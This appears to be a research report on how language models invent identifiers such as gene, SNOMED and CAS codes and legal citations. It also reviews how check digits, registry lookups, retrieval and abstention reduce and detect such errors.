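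Genes allow a direct comparison, because each one has both an arbitrary number and a symbol that hints at its name. The gene for tumour protein p53, for example, has the number HGNC:11998 and the symbol TP53. In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked GPT-4o for both, and for codes from the HPO and the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do. They also counted how many articles in PubMed Central contain each identifier.

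| Identifier | Average number of articles containing it | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gene number | 1.0 | 8.5% |
| HPO code | 1.0 | 8.8% |
| Gene Ontology code | 8.9 | 33.3% |
| Gene symbol | 9,309 | 98.7% |

This roughly fits the singleton argument that models do worst on facts that appear about once. The gene symbols' advantage may therefore come from frequency as much as from meaning. The samples left out codes that never appear in the literature, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the HPO and the Gene Ontology, so accuracy across the full registries would presumably be lower.

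Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with pictures. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, they showed 27 images of patients with rare diseases to ChatGPT-4o and asked for the most obvious HPO terms and their identifiers. It gave 117 terms, of which 67 had the wrong identifier and 40 did not exist in the HPO. At least 27 of the wrong identifiers must therefore have been attached to real terms, and a program could have fixed those by looking up the name.

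The registry wasn't enough on its own either. Ten junior doctors searched a Chinese HPO website by hand and described 20.4 percent of the images correctly. Ten others saw ChatGPT's suggestions before searching the same site and got 67.4 percent right. ChatGPT alone got 48 percent right. Most of the doctors said they had trouble finding suitable terms, and the suggestions gave them something to search for. But the suggestions could mislead. ChatGPT missed the extra fingers or toes of a patient with Bardet-Biedl syndrome, and only 4 of the 10 doctors who saw its answer got that image right, compared with 6 of the 10 who didn't. No group had the suggestions without the website, so the study can't separate the registry's contribution from the doctors' own judgment.

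### Training a model on the registry

A developer could try to make a model memorise a registry's contents instead of connecting the model to the registry. Pericharla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 600 pairs of terms and codes from the HPO and 600 from the Gene Ontology. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 0.5 to 21.2 percent for the HPO and from 1.0 to 43.7 percent for the Gene Ontology.

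Almost none of this improvement carried over to other codes. On HPO terms left out of the training, the model correctly answered 0.2 percent that it had previously got wrong. On Gene Ontology terms, 1.2 percent of its answers were newly right and 1.3 percent newly wrong. It did improve on unseen gene symbols, with 8.2 percent newly right and 4.3 percent newly wrong, because a gene symbol, unlike an arbitrary code, resembles the name it stands for.

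Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, got further with the same model, raising its recall of 800 HPO codes from 1.1 to 71.9 percent. A database lookup would return all 800. Training also introduced errors. Of the 44 Gene Ontology codes the model gave correctly at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, mostly ones that were not in the training set. Pericharla and colleagues treat such training as a way to study how models learn, and say that lookup is more reliable for practical use.

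### What a check digit can catch

Some registries build a test into the identifier itself. The last digit of a CAS number is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other digits. Water's number is 7732-18-5. Set aside the final 5, read the remaining digits from right to left, and multiply them by 1, 2, 3 and so on:

8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

The last digit of 105 is 5, which matches. If a model writes 7732-18-4, software can reject it without consulting CAS.

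The check-digit test misses about a tenth of pure guesses, because a random final digit is right one time in ten. It also misses some small slips. Changing the second 7 in water's number, 7732-18-5, to a 5 lowers the weighted total by exactly 10, which leaves the check digit the same, so 7532-18-5 also passes.

A check digit shows only that a CAS number is well formed, not that CAS has assigned it or that it belongs to the right substance. Ethanol's number, 64-17-5, passes the test even when a model gives it for water. HPO and ICD-10 codes have no check digit, so software has to look them up.

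### Frontier models and SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) used the digit to study how three models invent codes. The researchers gave the models hospital discharge summaries and asked for a SNOMED code for each clinical phrase, in four versions of the task. The table shows the share of distinct codes that could never exist because they broke SNOMED's format rules.

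| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases, give their exact positions and write the codes | 18.7% | 41.6% | 54.5% |
| Find the phrases and write the codes | 27.7% | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Write codes for phrases that the researchers had marked | 36.9% | 34.1% | 51.5% |
| Find the phrases, then choose from five retrieved codes | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

These figures count each different code once. With repeats included, the share of nonexistent codes among those the models wrote from memory falls to 10.9–19.3 percent, presumably because the models repeated common, real codes many times. Newer models have replaced all three, so current rates may be lower.

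The models did worse when the phrases were marked than when they had to find the phrases themselves. With marked phrases, they had to write a code for every phrase, including ones they might otherwise have skipped, and the instructions didn't let them decline. But letting them decline doesn't seem to be enough. When the models also had to give positions, the prompt told them to write 000000000 if they were unsure, and both Claude models had their highest error rates on that task.

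Many of the worst errors involved short abbreviations for blood tests, such as "MCH" and "MCV". GPT-5.2 sometimes answered these with codes from LOINC, a separate registry of laboratory tests. Its code for MCV, 787-2, was correct in LOINC but useless in a SNOMED field. The error rate was almost uncorrelated with how often a condition came up in patient notes (a correlation of −0.04). This is consistent with the gene results, because doctors' notes mention conditions far more often than codes.

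#### How the check digit performed

Born and colleagues report that in most settings more than 99 percent of hallucinated codes had the wrong check digit. This seems to be a share of the malformed codes. But their tables imply that 96 to 99 percent of all the nonexistent codes were malformed, so the check digit would catch nearly all of them. (The paper's conclusion puts the malformed share at about a third, which doesn't fit its own tables.)

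Random guessing would produce a wrong check digit only about 90 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that the models often wrote a real code with one digit changed. SNOMED's formula is stronger than CAS's and catches every error of that kind.

A hospital could therefore remove most invented SNOMED codes with a few lines of software and no database, but many of the remaining codes would still be wrong. When the researchers marked the phrases, 48 to 65 percent of the real codes that the models wrote were wrong for the phrase. SNOMED had retired 3.6 to 4.7 percent of the codes written from memory. Other codes came from extensions maintained by particular organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. All of these pass the check digit test. A lookup in the current US edition would catch the retired codes, but someone would still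 have to compare each code's meaning with the doctor's words.

#### What retrieval did

In the retrieval version, the model first listed the phrases. Software then compared each phrase with SNOMED's official names and returned the five closest matches, and the model picked one. The two Claude models each wrote one nonexistent code this way, and GPT-5.2 wrote none. Software could have blocked both codes by accepting only those from the five matches.

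But most of the codes were wrong. Precision, the share of codes that matched the answer key, was between 15.6 and 20.4 percent. The same models scored 68.5 to 72.3 percent when they found the phrases and wrote the codes from memory. The search is a likely cause, since an abbreviation such as "MCH" looks nothing like an official name. If the right code isn't among the five the search returns, the model can't choose it.

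However, the models did better with retrieval (41 to 45 percent) than without it (17 to 27 percent) on another score in the paper, which gives partial credit for codes with similar meanings. So retrieval may often have led to a neighbouring code, such as a slightly broader one. The answer key also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells medical coding software, and they built much of the key with that software, so a model could lose points for dividing up phrases differently. This doesn't affect the counts of nonexistent codes, which depend only on SNOMED's official list.

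Older software such as KIRI, which won an earlier competition on the same summaries, can't invent codes because it selects them from a dictionary. Its precision was 77.3 percent and it found 77.9 percent of the coded phrases, although unlike the language models, it had been trained on examples from the same answer key.

### Correcting codes after the model writes them

The SNOMED experiment had the model choose from retrieved codes. Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, let the model write a code first and then corrected it, much like the two-stage method for academic references. At University Hospital Essen in Germany, they trained a medium-sized open model to extract diagnoses, procedures and medicines from discharge letters. The correction worked like this:

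1. Software takes the name the model extracted, such as a diagnosis, and finds the ten entries with the closest meaning in a catalogue of codes.
2. For ICD codes, it adds the official descriptions.
3. A smaller model picks the most plausible code, which replaces the original.
4. If even the closest entry is a weak match, the original code stays.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The last column shows the uncorrected score from another table in the same paper, for what appears to be the same task.

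| Type of code | Before correction | After correction | Uncorrected score in the other table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (full ICD-10 code) | 0.731 | 0.867 | 0.840 |
| Procedure | 0.635 | 0.730 | 0.635 |
| Medicine | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.937 |

The procedure codes provide the best evidence that the correction helped, because the two uncorrected scores agree. For diagnoses the gain could be from 3 to 14 points, and for medicines the correction may have made things slightly worse.

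For diagnoses, the correction improved the final digits of the code, which carry the least meaning. The model was already good at choosing the right ICD chapter, the broadest level of the classification, and that score barely changed (0.958 before the correction and 0.954 after).

These scores come from artificial letters, which another language model wrote from the hospital's structured records. The correction catalogue included the hospital's own list of codes and descriptions, drawn from the same records, so it may have matched the test unusually well. On 30 real letters, clinicians judged 78.9 percent of the main diagnoses correct after correction, but there was no uncorrected version for comparison. In the fourth step, an invented code also stays in place whenever the search finds no close match, though a check that the code exists would be easy to add.

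### Giving a model the name of a molecule

Sometimes a user already has a correct identifier and wants to know about the thing it identifies. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested this case with ChemIDBench, a set of 896 approved drugs. They asked seven open models what each drug treats, giving its common name, systematic chemical name or SMILES string.

The models identified a drug's medical use correctly 22.5 to 43.5 percent of the time from its common name, but only 0.9 to 3.7 percent of the time from its SMILES string. When asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, every model did 13 to 28 points better with SMILES. The string shows the molecule's structure, but people write about its medical use under the drug's name.

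Saadi and Wang then gave six of the models the SMILES string and the name together:

| Model | SMILES only | SMILES and name | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 2.1% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 3.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.8% | 42.5% | 43.5% |

Adding the name recovered 91.8 to 99.4 percent of the accuracy lost with SMILES. Qwen2-72B, for example, lost 42.7 points and regained 41.7.

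The models had trouble even with molecules they could recognise. ChemDFM-v2.0, which has extra training in chemistry, wrote the correct name for 62 of the SMILES strings. It correctly identified what 40.3 percent of those drugs treat when given the name, but only 3.2 percent when given the SMILES string. A lookup that turns the string into a name could therefore help even if the model can work out the name when asked.

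The researchers put the name in the prompt themselves, so this experiment measures the value of having the right name, not of a live connection to a database. The models are also small or old, and a frontier model might handle SMILES much better.

A further test used names from ChEMBL and added questions about how the drugs work. When the models were given the name, their accuracy rose from 0.6–5.4 percent to 14.2–26.8 percent. They were still wrong most of the time, but they had to answer from memory. ChEMBL records what approved drugs treat, so a tool that fetched the drug's entry could have supplied the answer as well as the name.

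A lookup that returns the wrong name would often mislead a model. When Saadi and Wang paired one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name, the models they tested identified the molecule by the false name in 60 to 87 percent of cases. When asked directly whether a string and a name matched, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules.

UniProt, a protein database, gives each protein an arbitrary accession number such as P04637. Given only this number, five models correctly said where in the cell a protein is found at most 23.9 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 27 percent or more. For the four models that knew the gene symbols well, adding the symbol closed almost the entire gap.

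### Tests with chemical and gene databases

Software has connected language models to chemical databases since at least 2023, when researchers released the agent ChemCrow. According to the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), such agents must first identify which substance the user means, and ChemCrow did this by converting names to structures and looking them up in databases. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) reports that a later agent with more tools did much better than a plain model on specialised chemistry tasks, but no better on general chemistry questions, where most of its errors were in reasoning.

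Few recent experiments compare the same model with and without PubChem or ChEMBL. Existing comparisons usually test databases together with calculators and other software, so a higher score doesn't show what the database contributed. The evidence that a chemical registry reduces invented identifiers is therefore mostly indirect.

There is better evidence for gene databases. In 2023, *GeneGPT* described a way to teach a model to query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, SeqSnap, on GPT-4o. Their paper, *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, compared it with GPT-4o alone on 16 tasks of 100 questions each.

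One task was to name the chromosome that carries a given SNP, a place where people's DNA differs by a single letter. SNP identifiers are arbitrary, and GPT-4o got almost all of these questions wrong, while SeqSnap got them all right. SeqSnap also retrieved the correct DNA sequence for every location in another task, and matched 92 percent of human DNA fragments to the right chromosome, which GPT-4o couldn't do from memory.

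But SeqSnap did badly at converting gene identifiers from Ensembl, another genome database, into gene symbols. GPT-4o got 99 percent of these questions wrong on its own and 99 percent right with web browsing. SeqSnap's software sends only a few kinds of request to NCBI, such as SNP searches and sequence matching, which probably explains its poor result.

Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, gave models records from about 60 biomedical databases at once. In one test, models had to identify the gene that matters most to how a drug treats a disease. With the records, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.8 to 78.6 percent and GPT-4o mini's rose from 51 to 75.8 percent, so the smaller model with records beat the larger one without them. Overall accuracy didn't improve on questions about which drug acts on a given biological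 process.

These questions asked for a gene or a drug by name, so wrong answers were mostly real genes and drugs, not invented ones. The researchers had also matched the drugs and diseases in each question to the right database entries in advance. A real user's question would need the same matching, and every mistake would send the model to the wrong record.

Agents can also ignore a correct result. *Crucible* (2026), a test of chemistry agents, describes one that had to identify an unknown compound. A tool reported that the agent's preferred candidate had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put the candidate with the correct formula second.

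## Would web search or a better model do as well?

Most experiments so far have compared a model that could consult a registry with one that had only its memory. The registry usually helped, but other changes might help as much. A stronger model remembers more facts. Web search finds many of the same records without a special connection. Developers can train a model to decline to answer when unsure. Companies such as LexisNexis sell access to private databases that are more complete than the free ones. If any of these works as well, there is less reason to connect AI systems to public registries.

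To isolate the registry's effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions with no tools, with web search and with a registry. A legal version could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred questions, including some about judgments issued after the model's training data ended.
2. Run the model in all three conditions with identical instructions, which allow it to answer "I don't know".
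3. Look up every case it cites in Westlaw, so that CourtListener isn't both the tool and the answer key.
4. Count invented cases, misused real cases, refusals and correct answers separately.
5. Repeat the test with a weaker model and a newer one, to see whether the registry's advantage shrinks.

In the web search condition, a search engine can lead the model to CourtListener's own pages, so the researchers need to decide whether to allow them. They can allow the pages to test whether a dedicated connection adds anything to ordinary search, or block them to test whether the records themselves matter.

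Existing studies cover parts of this design. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, compared web search alone with web search plus a registry, but they tested only how well models described real papers, not how often models invented papers.

### Five models with and without a medical guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested conditions close to the first and third. They asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without access to the German clinical guideline on the disease. Software split the 156-page guideline into short passages, searched them by meaning and by keyword, and gave the model the five best matches.

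Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers against reference answers taken from the guideline. It wasn't told which answers had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or invented details.

| Model | Hallucinated answers, memory only | With guideline | Accuracy, memory only | With guideline |
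|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |

With the guideline, the share of hallucinated answers across the five models fell from 42 to 4 percent. Accuracy rose significantly only for the three weaker models, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek already scored above 4 out of 5 and had little room to improve. On 25 further questions, all five models improved significantly.

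In the table, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28 percent of its answers without the guideline, while Mistral Small, the smallest of the four open models, hallucinated in 4 percent with it. The two had similar accuracy.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Surgeons also rated the answers, but they could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5 percent of the time, so their ratings weren't blind. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the AI judge, although they had validated it against the same surgeons. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3 percent of Mistral's answers from memory, compared with 7.3 percent of answers from a GPT-5 assistant that had the guideline. The researchers don't consider those figures comparable with the later ones, but the difference shows how much a hallucination rate depends on who rates the answers.

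Answers that used the guideline were also shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. The reduction in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

Unlike a registry, a guideline is a single document of recommendations, without separate records and identifiers. The researchers also wrote the questions from the guideline, so it always contained the answer, but a search for a judgment or a chemical may find no record. The study therefore shows roughly the most that retrieval can do when the right text is available.

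It has no web search condition either. The closest comparison is ConsensusGPT, an assistant from the earlier round that also ran on GPT-5 but searched the scientific literature. It scored 3.50 for accuracy and the GPT-5 assistant with the guideline scored 3.80, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a broad search may come close to the official text on accuracy, though the raters weren't blind here either.

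### ChatGPT and specialist legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares ChatGPT, using web search, with three tools built on legal databases, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. In July 2025 Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave each product 200 US legal research questions, one of which it discarded because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them.

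ChatGPT scored 80 percent for accuracy, and the specialist tools scored between 78 and 81 percent. The specialist tools averaged 6 points higher on a separate score for citing valid and relevant sources. ChatGPT beat them on that score only for questions that depended on the latest information, probably because it could search the whole web, while they often search only their own databases.

One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT correctly named two of the three states but cited an article instead of the laws. The specialist tools found none or only some of the states. On a question about campaign contribution limits, all the specialist tools found the answer, while ChatGPT referred the user to the Federal Election Commission's website.

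These results suggest that web search can match a legal database in accuracy but is somewhat worse at finding a source a lawyer could cite. They don't show how often each product invents a case, because a citation score can also fall when a case is real but irrelevant, or when a stronger authority was available.

The products may also run on different underlying models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the database from that of the model. Users can connect ChatGPT to Midpage, so a fairer test could run the same model first with web search and then with the legal database.

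The choice of products may also have affected the results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the biggest companies are missing. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test but kept its results private. Companies are more likely to withdraw after a poor result. Vals also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

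The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools in *Hallucination-Free* made fewer errors than GPT-4, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the database either. Private legal databases consist largely of public judgments and statutes, to which the companies add page numbers, summaries and citators. The tools' success would be evidence that curated records help, but it wouldn't show that a free collection without those additions helps as much.

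### Google's experiment with official statistics

In 2024, Google tried connecting models to public statistics in its DataGemma project. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on 101 questions, using Data Commons, a free Google collection of more than 250 billion figures from census bureaus, the United Nations and other public bodies.

In the first method, a specially trained model wrote its answer from memory and added a short query beside each statistic. Software sent the query to Data Commons and displayed the official figure next to the model's own. The model's own figures were right 5 to 17 percent of the time, depending on its size, and the Data Commons figures were right about 58 percent of the time. Most errors in the Data Commons figures occurred because the software returned a related statistic instead of the right one.

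In the second method, a small model turned the user's question into several queries. Software fetched whole tables from Data Commons, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the answer from them. About 99 percent of the roughly 200 statistics in these answers were accurate. Without the tables, Gemini gave only 28 statistics across all the questions, and 39 percent were accurate.

The second method scored far higher than the first, but the researchers measured accuracy differently. They checked whether the first method gave the right official figure for the question, and whether the second copied the number correctly from the table, so a figure from the wrong table could still count as accurate. The 99 percent therefore shows that models copy numbers well. They were worse at drawing conclusions from those numbers, with between 6 and 20 percent of the conclusions wrong. Other conclusions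 went beyond the data, for example by inferring from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

The bigger problem was finding any data. The second method produced statistics from Data Commons for only 24 to 29 percent of the questions, because Data Commons often lacked the right dataset and the small model often wrote poor queries. Data Commons also has much more detail on the United States than on other countries, so results would probably be worse elsewhere.

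In September 2025 Google released an MCP server for Data Commons, so developers no longer have to train a special model to write the queries. Still, the server can't supply datasets that Data Commons lacks.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that declines to answer when it lacks the information avoids inventing anything, even without a registry. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures it with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience.

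Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals)

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly and shows how the model responds to them. A wrong answer may be a guess, or the model may have learned something false.

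Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent would answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly, and the one with a rate of 4 percent would answer 16 wrongly.

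Higher accuracy doesn't make a model more cautious about answering. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answered about 59 percent correctly and only about 5 percent wrongly.

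Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent in late 2025, while Argon's is 4 percent. The questions have changed since then, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop.

These rates describe how models recall information without looking it up. They don't predict how often GPT-6.2 Astra would invent a case if it could search CourtListener, or how often Gemini 4 Argon would misread a real one. Most of the questions also ask for facts rather than citations.

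Abstention also has a drawback, because a lawyer who needs an authority can't use even an honest refusal. Carbon gave no answer or only a partial answer to about 37 percent of the questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions.

The phrasing of a question can affect whether a model abstains. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested older open models on concepts that don't exist. The models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a concept meant, and were wrong 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. Asking a model to confirm that a case is real may therefore catch some inventions, but Schwartz tried this with *Varghese* and got the wrong answer. Models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

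Abstention and registries work better together. A model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the missing fact, whereas one that confidently produces a false page number may never check it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models may suit this kind of work even if they have less knowledge.

### Will registries matter less as models improve?

There is some evidence that better models will do as well. In November 2025 the best models answered 39 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. By October 2026 the best answered 68 percent, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the accuracy gain from retrieval may shrink as models learn more of the content.

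A poor collection can even make a good model perform worse. *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested five older open models on medical exam questions, giving them other exam questions to consult. The table shows each model's F1 score from memory and its best score with any of three search methods.

| Model | Memory only | Best score with retrieval |
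|---|---|---|
| Phi4 14B | 66.2 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| MedLLaMA-13B | 46.5 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.9 | 28.4 |

The better a model did on its own, the more it lost. Old exam questions are a poor substitute for a medical reference, so official records might not do the same harm. Still, a developer can't assume that every extra source will help a capable model.

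However, recall has improved less for obscure identifiers than these results might suggest. GPT-5.1, for example, invented a larger share of its legal citations than GPT-4o did.

A model's training data cannot include judgments, papers or drug approvals that came after its cutoff date. This is a strong reason to look things up, but not necessarily in a registry, because web search can find new material too. In the Vals test, ChatGPT cited better sources than the specialist tools on the most recent questions. New material also takes time to reach registries, as the missing records for new academic papers showed.

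Web search also depends partly on registries. A search engine can find the text of a new judgment only if a court, a non-profit or a company has put it online. Otherwise it may find only a news story or a law firm's summary, which may leave out the paragraph that matters. It can also find pages that repeat an invented reference, and some fake papers already have several citations.

Citations written by AI would still need outside checking even if models rarely made mistakes. Suppose a model invents one citation in every 1,000, and its errors are independent. About 2 percent of briefs with 20 citations would then contain at least one invented case. A court that received 5,000 such briefs would get about 100 of these, and the judge could identify them only by looking up the citations.

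A judge usually doesn't know which model a lawyer used or whether it had web search. Asking another model to check the brief from memory has the same weakness as the original draft, particularly for recent cases. GPT-5.1 showed this when it raised false alarms about new papers. The judge therefore needs to check the brief against a record that doesn't come from any model.

Vollmer and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine. They expect the lasting benefit of retrieval to be that a doctor can trace each recommendation to a particular version of the guideline. Their results show that retrieval alone does not guarantee this. On their measure of whether citations matched the retrieved text, GPT-5 scored 89 percent, while the four open models scored 51 to 65 percent.

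Outsiders can check a citation this way even if the AI system that produced it has no connection to the registry. The case for keeping official records open to search therefore doesn't depend on whether connectors outperform web search.

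## What happens when a registry is incomplete, out of date or wrong?

A judge who looks up a citation and finds nothing has to decide whether someone invented the case or the registry doesn't hold it. A match can mislead too, because a later court may have overruled the case, or the entry may be false.

### Why "not found" doesn't mean "does not exist"

How much an empty result proves depends on two numbers. Let f be the share of citations that are invented, and c the registry's coverage, which is the share of real items it contains. If no invented citation matches a record, the chance that an unmatched citation is invented is

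f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

In the Princeton test, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its case citations. Out of 10,000 such citations, 657 would be fake and 9,343 real. A registry with 99 percent coverage would lack about 93 of the real ones, so about 88 percent of the unmatched citations would be fake. With 90 percent coverage it would lack 934, and only about 41 percent would be fake. (The 6.57 percent includes citations like *Petersen*, which match a real page, so the true figures are a little lower.)

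A registry's average coverage can also hide large gaps. A registry might hold 99 percent of all judgments but only 60 percent of last month's. An unmatched citation to a case from last month would then have about a 15 percent chance of being fake.

In June 2025 Bob Ambrogi tested CiteCheck AI, which looks up citations in CourtListener, for the legal technology site LawSites. It caught all the invented cases in the *Mata* filing. Ambrogi then added a few fake citations to one of his own appeal briefs. The checker caught those too, but it also rejected several valid citations. Some had only a Westlaw number, which the checker couldn't find in CourtListener, and they got the same message as the fakes. Others failed because of abbreviations. The brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where CourtListener had "United States Department of Justice", and the two case names scored 71.7 percent for similarity,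 below the threshold of 80. Ambrogi didn't mind, since he would rather check a good citation twice than miss a bad one. But a court that relied on the same message could wrongly accuse a lawyer of inventing a case.

The same mistake can invalidate a whole study. In January 2026 a researcher reported that he could not trace 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. He withdrew the claim that November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the 939 "phantom" citations against the papers' source files and found that none was fabricated. Most were real works whose details his software had garbled when reading the PDFs, for example by joining a DOI to the word after it. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

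The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. The first audit had missed all 13. At that rate, even if a registry covered 99 percent of real references, only about 12 percent of the unmatched ones would be fake, and the rest would be false alarms. Like *Petersen*, two of the 13 had an identifier that led to a real record. Each gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper, but with invented authors and an altered title.

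References from AI models are more likely to be fake when they can't be matched in a registry, but many are not. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined 100 titles that GPT-5.1 had supplied and that the researchers couldn't match in Dimensions, a large index of research. Another model searched the web for them and classified 28 as fabricated, 51 as real works with inaccurate titles, and 21 as correct titles that the lookup had missed. Of 100 unmatched titles from the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were fabricated.

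Even an audit that counts only references missing from several registries can be wrong if those registries are incomplete. Columbia University researchers used four registries in an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, so a real paper missing from all four would count as fabricated.

A registry can help by publishing its coverage in detail, by court, volume and date. An empty result then becomes much more informative. *Varghese* supposedly began at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. If CourtListener could confirm that it holds every case in that volume, the missing entry would be close to proof that the case is fake. For a Westlaw number, it would have to reply that it can't tell. CourtListener's 404 code doesn't separate these situations, and a registry built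 for software should have a different reply for each:

- **Match:** a record exists, and its name or title agrees with the citation.
- **Conflict:** a record exists, but under a different name.
- **No record:** the registry covers this volume or period fully and has no such item.
- **Outside coverage:** the registry doesn't cover this kind of item, or covers it only in part.
- **Not checked:** the lookup failed, so the software should try again.

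İlter's second audit kept server failures separate from "not found", so that a real paper would not be suspected of being fake just because a server didn't answer. Improving coverage takes longer. Free Law Project (2026) is scanning printed volumes of case law to fill gaps in CourtListener, and has asked libraries for books that nobody has digitised.

### Real records that no longer apply

A lookup can return a perfectly genuine record that nobody should rely on any more. In each field, the warning is in a different place:

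| Record | What can happen to it | Where the warning is |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | A later court overrules or reverses it | A citator |
| Statute | The legislature amends or repeals it | A dated version history |
| Research paper | The journal retracts it | Retraction Watch, Crossref, PubMed |
| Medical code | The issuer retires it | A status field in the current release |

Case law has the weakest free warnings that a record is no longer valid. The main American citators, Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law, all employ legal editors who read later decisions and attach coloured flags to earlier ones (*Validate Your Authority*, 2026). There is no free equivalent, and this already affects what people build. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose designers decided against covering all state and federal case law because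 the results would not show whether a case was still good law. The paper cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions.

Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* scheduled the launch of its free citator for 2026, but the tool was still unfinished in mid-November. It will use AI to do the editors' reading, and one experiment suggests how hard that is. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases each opinion overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73 percent completely right and GPT-5 got 71 percent. GPT-5 scored 82 percent on opinions since 1954 but only 35 percent on those before 1882. Newer models may well do better. But a citator also has to find the overruling opinion, and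 many later courts weaken a case without using the word "overrule".

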